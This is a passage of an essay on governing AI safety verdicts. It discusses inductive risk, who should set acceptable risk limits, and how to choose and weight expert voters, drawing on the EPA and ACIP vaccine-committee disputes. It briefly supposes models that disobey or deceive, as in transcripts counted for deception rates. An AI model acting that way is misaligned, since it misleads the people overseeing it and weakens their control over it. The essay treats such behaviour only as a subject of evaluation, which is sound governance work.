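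Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He added that one standard of acceptance could not fit every use, since people may want more certainty about a vaccine for children than about the same vaccine for animals. Likewise, a 2% chance that a model will disobey might be tolerable in a video game but not at a power station.

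Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey could answer that she is only stating how confident she is, not accepting a further hypothesis about the world.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas identified a more practical difficulty. Scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion, and those choices affect any probability they report. In her main example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as cancer will miss fewer real tumours but raise more false alarms.

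People reading a model's transcripts would face the same choice. If 4 of 1,000 transcripts show clear deception and another 16 could show deception or confusion, the deception rate could be from 0.4% to 2%. A reader who fears approving a dangerous model more than blocking a good one has a reason to count the borderline cases.

Douglas is right that experts cannot remove every value judgement from their estimates, but Jeffrey's division of labour still helps. The experts can publish both rates and the 16 transcripts instead of choosing one rate. A few people with different fears could also classify the transcripts separately, to show how much the choice mattered. The estimate would still contain value judgements, but they would be smaller and easier to see than in a single vote for "safe".

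Jeffrey's approach has another limit in alignment. If one expert reports a probability near zero and another reports 99%, the people who set the acceptable level of risk still have to choose which expert to believe, and their value judgement does not help with that choice.

### Who gets to choose the limit?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. A dietitian may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she has no right to plan his meals. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about which experts should rule them. By this argument, an alignment researcher who understands the dangers better than the public is not thereby entitled to choose the acceptable level of risk too.

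The argument also applies to critics. If the next serious incident happens just as Yudkowsky predicted, he will deserve more attention, but not the power to close laboratories. Estlund values democratic procedures partly because he expects them to do better than chance at finding good answers, but he does not think the public can make something true by voting for it. A legislature could also delegate the decision to experts, as it does with drug approvals. Their authority would then come from the legislature and not from their knowledge alone.

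Experts seem to want a large part in this choice. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements about the points at which a developer should have to take extra precautions. They used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
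| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |
| Limits on risk should rest on what experts find acceptable | 0.63 |
| Limits on risk should rest on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The experts supported input from AI companies slightly more than input from the people most affected, though they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). They were neutral about basing risk limits on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. That is reasonable, since someone who drives to work has not agreed to a similar risk from AI. But experts' own tolerance for risk is not obviously a better basis.

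Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, but it can't show how experts and the public differ. The 45 participants chose to take part, and they answered six open-ended questions instead of rating the same statements. They included Bengio and two other well-known AI researchers, Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker. Schuett and colleagues report that three people took part in both exercises, although four names appear on both participant lists.

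Surveys of ordinary people give a better idea of what they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Almost all of them (94%) expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. Another question is more informative because it involved a trade-off. Faced with a 5% risk of catastrophe, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk to 0.5%.

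About half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By the formula above, they treat a catastrophe as more than 99 times as bad as losing those benefits. The choices were hypothetical, and Noetel uses the answers to argue for stricter regulation, so the answers should not set a legal limit by themselves. But they show that ordinary people can answer questions about acceptable risk without knowing how a model works.

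### Three kinds of standing

A critic from outside the field could have a vote on the facts, a vote on how much risk is acceptable, or a right to a written answer. Nobody can tell at the time whether a persistent critic will turn out to be right, so a good arrangement would let a critic who is right change the result while limiting the harm from one who is wrong.

| Standing | If the critic is wrong | If the critic is right |
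|---|---|---|
| Vote on the facts | Can change a close result for the worse | Usually loses unless she persuades other voters |
| Vote on acceptable risk | Does little harm if voters set the limit before seeing the estimate | Cannot correct a bad estimate |
| Right to a written answer | Takes up time but cannot change the result alone | Can make voters check their work, but they may still dismiss her |

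Critics who call every model unsafe have the most power in a vote on the facts when opinion is already divided. If 42 of 60 voters call a model safe, it passes a two-thirds threshold with 70%. Adding four such critics reduces the share to 66%, and the model fails. If they are right about this model, they have prevented a disaster, but only by luck, since they would have voted the same way on a safe one.

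Critics outside the field should be able to qualify as voters on the same terms as everybody else, and their opinions should not disqualify them. A sceptic who can find planted flaws in some models and correctly clear others has shown that she can tell flawed models from sound ones, whatever she thinks about superintelligence. But an electorate should not reserve seats for well-known critics, since that would reward them for never changing their minds.

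A vote on acceptable risk suits the wider public better, but people should choose the limit before they hear the estimate for a particular model. If they already know that a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, those who want the model can choose 4% and those who fear it can choose 2%. Voting first would still let someone who wrongly believes that every model is deadly ask for a very low limit, but she couldn't adjust it to block a particular model. This vote would not have helped the sheep farmers with the bentonite experiment, because they were right about a fact rather than about how much risk to accept.

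One farmer with a vote on a committee of radiation scientists would probably have been outvoted. A right to a written answer would have helped the farmers more, because the scientists would have had to explain why fenced sheep would stay healthy. They could have tested this cheaply by penning a few sheep for some weeks.

But a panel can also avoid the question in a written reply. The farmers asked the Ministry of Agriculture for measurements of caesium on the high hills from before Chernobyl, to check its claim that there had been no significant contamination. According to Wynne, the ministry first referred them to a document with only later measurements, and then to earlier ones from the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry either had no such data or was hiding it. A useful right to an answer would require the panel to address the critic's question, admit when it lacks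 the evidence, and say what result would prove her right. If the test is easy to run, the panel should run it before voting.

The main drawback of hearing critics would be the time it takes to answer them. If 300 critics each filed an objection that took three hours to answer, the members of a 60-person panel would spend 15 hours each on replies. With 3,000 objections, they would spend 150 hours each, and a campaign could delay a verdict just by sending letters. The panel could answer similar objections together and refuse to reopen one without new evidence or a new argument. This would limit the time spent on mistaken critics and still let those who were right return when the evidence changed. Somebody outside the panel could check a sample of the refusals in case the panel was dismissing good objections.

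Critics who think the panel is asking the wrong question need an answer before the organisers write the ballot. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection might persuade the organisers to ask whether a model is safe for a particular use, with particular safeguards, instead of whether it is safe in general. Once voting has started, the panel can acknowledge that the objection has merit but can no longer do much about it.

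## Who picks the voters, and how can the criteria be combined?

Somebody has to decide whether a paper counts as work on alignment, whether a grant is large enough to matter, and whether a critic's objection is new. To decide well, that person needs some of the expertise that the eligibility rule is meant to find. If the organisers appoint an expert to choose the voters, they face the same problem in choosing that expert.

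Whoever picks the voters must also be picked by someone, and this regress has to stop somewhere. A legislature can give the job to an official whose authority comes from the law rather than from expertise. Existing experts can choose new ones, though this assumes the existing experts are competent. Or the organisers can rely on results that a non-expert can read, such as how many planted flaws a candidate found, but then someone has to decide which flaws to plant.

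A recent American case shows how far a non-expert can get in judging expertise. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge, reviewed the qualifications of its new members in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Some were easy to assess, such as a heart specialist and a psychiatrist, because he found no evidence that either had any experience with vaccines. Others needed more judgement. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025, and Murphy decided that this was probably not enough.

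According to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, Levi said he didn't understand how a judge could be qualified to assess this. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the government's lawyers made a similar complaint about "judicial credentialing". Murphy compared the members' official biographies with the committee's charter, which already required expertise in areas such as immunisation or vaccine research, so he did not have to decide anything about vaccines. Levi and the lawyers do have a point about borderline cases.

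With a specific written rule, most of the difficulty therefore falls on whoever writes it. A vaguer rule, such as the EU panel's requirement of "proven scientific impact", would give a judge much less guidance. No judge could determine which of two experienced alignment researchers has the better judgement.

### Governments, developers, peers, tests and lots

| Who or what decides | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
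|---|---|---|---|
| A government | The European Commission chose the EU panel | It answers to the public, at least indirectly | It may choose people who agree with it |
| The developer | OpenAI chose the four groups that assess it from inside | The voters get access quickly | The company picks its own judges |
| Peers | Members of the US National Academy of Sciences elect new members | The people choosing know the field | They may choose people who think as they do |
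| A test | Forecasting panels recruit superforecasters for their scores | Friends and reputation matter less | Whoever writes the test decides which skills count |
| A lot among qualified people | Many US appeals courts assign judges to cases more or less at random | Nobody can pick a friendly voter | Luck can produce an unrepresentative group |

Election by peers can make an electorate more uniform even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose 60% of the members belong to one school of thought, sincerely think its researchers are the best candidates, and use their majority to elect them to every vacancy. If a tenth of each school's members leave each year, the minority shrinks from 40% of the electorate to 24% after five years and 14% after ten.

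Drawing voters by lot prevents the organisers from hand-picking them, but the sample has to be large. Suppose 360 of 600 qualified people (60%) would call a model safe. If the organisers draw 60 of them, the chance that at least 40 will say "safe" is about one in six. That would give the model a two-thirds majority that it lacks in the full pool. Drawing 200 people reduces the chance of such a majority to about 1%, but then 200 people need access to the model. Somebody also has to decide who belongs in the pool of 600.

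Sharing the appointments among several bodies offers limited protection, because one body can still change the result. Suppose four bodies each appoint 15 of 60 voters, and 60% of each group would vote "safe", for a total of 36 votes. If one body instead appoints only people who always vote "safe", the total rises to 42, or 70%, and the model passes.

### The EPA's rule against its own grants

Whoever picks the voters can also shape the electorate by defining what counts as a conflict of interest. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held one of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. The ban covered 22 panels, according to Gilmer (2019).

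The stated reason was independence, which had some merit. A scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's grants may hesitate to tell it that its evidence is weak. Jackson Kelly's *Courts Reject Challenges to Directive Prohibiting EPA Grant Recipients from Participation* describes years of industry complaints that the agency filled panels with academics who were "heavily funded by and beholden to the EPA".

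But university scientists depend on grants, while industry scientists get their research money from their employers. The ban therefore fell mostly on academics, according to Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). It did not apply to a toxicologist employed by a chemical company. It also exempted people whose grants went to state, tribal or local governments, according to Midpage's *Physicians for Social Responsibility* (2019), which is inconsistent if the concern was the agency's money. Courthouse News reported that one adviser lost a seat on the Science Advisory Board after refusing to give up grant-funded research on water quality.

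The agency won at first, in February 2019, when a federal judge in Washington dismissed a challenge and ruled that Pruitt had acted within his authority. In 2020 the agency lost three times in a row, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. In one of those cases, an appeals court reversed the 2019 ruling and found the ban "arbitrary and capricious" (Reason's *Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*), a legal standard that an agency can fail by not explaining its decision properly. The court judged the agency's reasoning, so it did not settle whether a grant can bias an adviser.

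A rule for the alignment vote could have the same defect. If the organisers excluded everyone with government research money, they would lose many academics and nonprofit researchers but keep all the developers' staff. Before adopting any rule on conflicts of interest, they should list the people it would remove and check whether most of them lean toward the same answer.

### The vaccine committee

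The vaccine committee has more power than most advisory bodies because most private US health plans must cover the full cost of the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 of its members.

In a Wall Street Journal article that day, Kennedy wrote that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee and that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. He cited a 2000 congressional investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted in 1997 on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms.

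Control of the committee was another reason. According to a press release from Kennedy's department (HHS, 2025), the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

His evidence on conflicts was old. The 97% figure came from forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies had submitted in 2007, and a gap in a form is not necessarily a conflict (Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*). His statement did not detail any conflicts among the members he was removing (CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*). Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, found that the average share of members with a reported conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The most common tie was research funding. Since 2016,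 fewer than 1% had ties that paid them personally, such as consulting or owning shares. These figures rely on what members reported, so they would miss any ties that members hid.

Kennedy also wrote that most members probably meant well but worked within a system whose incentives and assumptions favoured industry. Disclosure forms can't address this concern, which resembles Goldman's worry about biases that a whole field shares. It is a reasonable argument for adding some well-informed critics, but a weak one for removing everyone, because it would rule out almost anybody who has spent a career on vaccines.

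Choosing members for the committee had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy named his first replacements two days after the removals. By March 2026 the committee had 15 members, and Murphy found that at most six of them had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six included two recent appointees whom Murphy had assumed were qualified without checking.

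The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In December 2025 they voted 8 to 3 that, for babies whose mothers test negative for hepatitis B, vaccination against the virus should be left to individual decisions. The change of voters probably explains most of the new advice.

Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and the new committee's challenged votes. American law requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the work they have to do, and he thought this one probably was not. The government has appealed only the suspension of the appointments.

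Kennedy's defenders say that new governments often replace advisers. In 2021 the Biden administration removed every member of two EPA science panels, and a court rejected a challenge, according to Malone and Malone in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Robert Malone is one of the suspended vaccine advisers). The Trump administration removed Biden-era members in 2025. Woodward and Zorn add that the committee only advises the CDC's director, and that Murphy suspended some people he had not found unqualified. At a hearing in October, the appeals judge David Barron said that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026)). These are serious objections to Murphy's remedy, but they do not show that the new members knew enough about vaccines.

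The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet. The committee has cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next one for February 2027, according to Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. The government asked for new nominations at the end of October. A new flu vaccine was approved in August without a recommendation from the committee, so private insurers do not have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that doctors' groups have written their own guidance.

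A dispute over who belongs in an alignment electorate could also outlast the model the electorate was meant to judge. The default outcome would then stand, and developers and critics might each set up a rival panel. Letting governments dismiss voters only one at a time, for a stated reason, would make a purge harder. But it would also protect an electorate that was badly chosen, as Kennedy believed the committee he inherited was.

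### Why requiring everything leaves almost nobody

One way to limit the choosers' discretion is to require every qualification at once. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidates, half have relevant publications, 10% have hands-on access, 20% have a scored forecasting record and 40% have no ties to developers. If these traits are independent, the number of people with all four is:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4

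The traits are probably not independent, because most people with deep access get it from their employer. If only 10% of those with access had no ties, instead of 40%, one voter would remain instead of four. Even with four voters, a developer could double the electorate by giving access to four more people who met the other conditions.

If the four qualifications were independent, requiring any three would leave 66 people, and requiring any two would leave 346. But common qualifications could then make up for missing rare ones. Among the 346 people, 144 would have publications and no ties, but no access or forecasting record. Among the 66, 36 would have everything except access.

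If the organisers gave voters access after choosing them, and replaced the forecasting record with a test, candidates would need only publications and independence at the start. Of the 1,000, 200 have both. If half of those passed the test, there would be 100 voters.

### Reserved seats and weighted votes

Another approach is to accept people who have only some of the qualifications and combine their votes. Suppose 300 people judge a model, and it needs two-thirds to pass:

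| Voters | Number | Qualifications | Votes for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 150 | Publications, no ties | 90 |
| Developers' researchers | 45 | Publications, access, forecasting record | 36 |
| Other developer staff | 60 | Access | 51 |
| Independent forecasters | 30 | Forecasting record, no ties | 12 |
| Outside evaluators | 15 | All four | 5 |

With equal votes, 194 of the 300 say "safe". That is 65%, so the model narrowly fails.

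The organisers could instead use a panel of 60, with 15 seats reserved for each qualification. They would need someone to certify each kind of competence, and a rule for people who qualify in several ways. If the members from each group voted in the same proportions as the whole group, 63% would say "safe". If half the seats went to people with access and ten to each of the other groups, 68% would, and the model would pass. Whoever divides the seats between the groups can therefore decide a close vote, even without choosing the voters.

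Outsiders can also influence reserved seats through the groups that supply the candidates, as with the patient and consumer seats on FDA committees. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 68% of patient groups, and 83% of the largest ones, receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. At 89% of meetings of the committee on nervous-system drugs, the consumer representative was active in a group that received drug-company money. An AI developer could similarly influence reserved seats without paying any voter, by funding the societies that nominate safety engineers or ethicists.

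Weighted votes make the balance of influence easier to see. If each voter in the example gets one point for each qualification, "safe" wins 62% of the points. If access counts for four points instead of one, "safe" wins 68% and the model passes. Someone who knew roughly how each group leaned could choose weights to get either result, so the organisers should fix the weights before anyone has seen the model. Voters could also gain points with little effort by posting a preprint or copying other people's forecasts. Weights based on tested accuracy, as in Cooke's method, would be less arbitrary, but they require enough test questions to measure each voter's accuracy.

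### Counting the same ballots several ways

The organisers don't have to settle on one set of weights. They can collect one ballot from everybody and publish the result for each electorate:

| Electorate | Voters | Share for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 65% |
| People with publications | 210 | 62% |
| People with access | 120 | 77% |
| People with a forecasting record | 90 | 59% |
| People without developer ties | 195 | 55% |

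Many people appear in several rows. Switzerland already counts ballots twice when it votes on constitutional changes, which need a majority of both voters and cantons. In 2020 a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

If all five electorates had given "safe" more than 80%, a decision-maker would not need to know which one contained the real experts. Here the model passes only among people with access. That could be because of what they have seen or because of their ties to developers.

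The outside evaluators help separate these explanations because they have access but no ties to the developer. Only 5 of the 15 (33%) say "safe", compared with 87 of the 105 developer staff (83%). This suggests that access did not reassure the staff, but this result doesn't show whether their jobs did. If 12 of the 15 evaluators had said "safe", access would have been the more likely explanation, and the decision-maker should have asked to show the academics the same evidence and let them vote again. However, 15 people is a small group, and evaluators may be unusually suspicious because their job is to look for flaws.

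This method requires linking each ballot to a record of the voter's qualifications, which makes secrecy harder to protect. If two published totals cover the same people except for one engineer, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn how she voted. The organisers should avoid publishing results for very small groups, or for groups that differ by only a few people.

Companies and their critics can also game the list of electorates. If they could choose which electorate to cite after seeing the results, a company would quote the 77% and its critics would quote the 55%. If a model had to pass in every electorate, critics would have a reason to propose more of them. If five electorates each had a 90% chance of approving a safe model, the chance that all five would approve it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The law should fix the list before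 the vote and set a rule for what happens if the electorates disagree. The rule could keep the model off the market until the voters without ties had examined whatever reassured the insiders.
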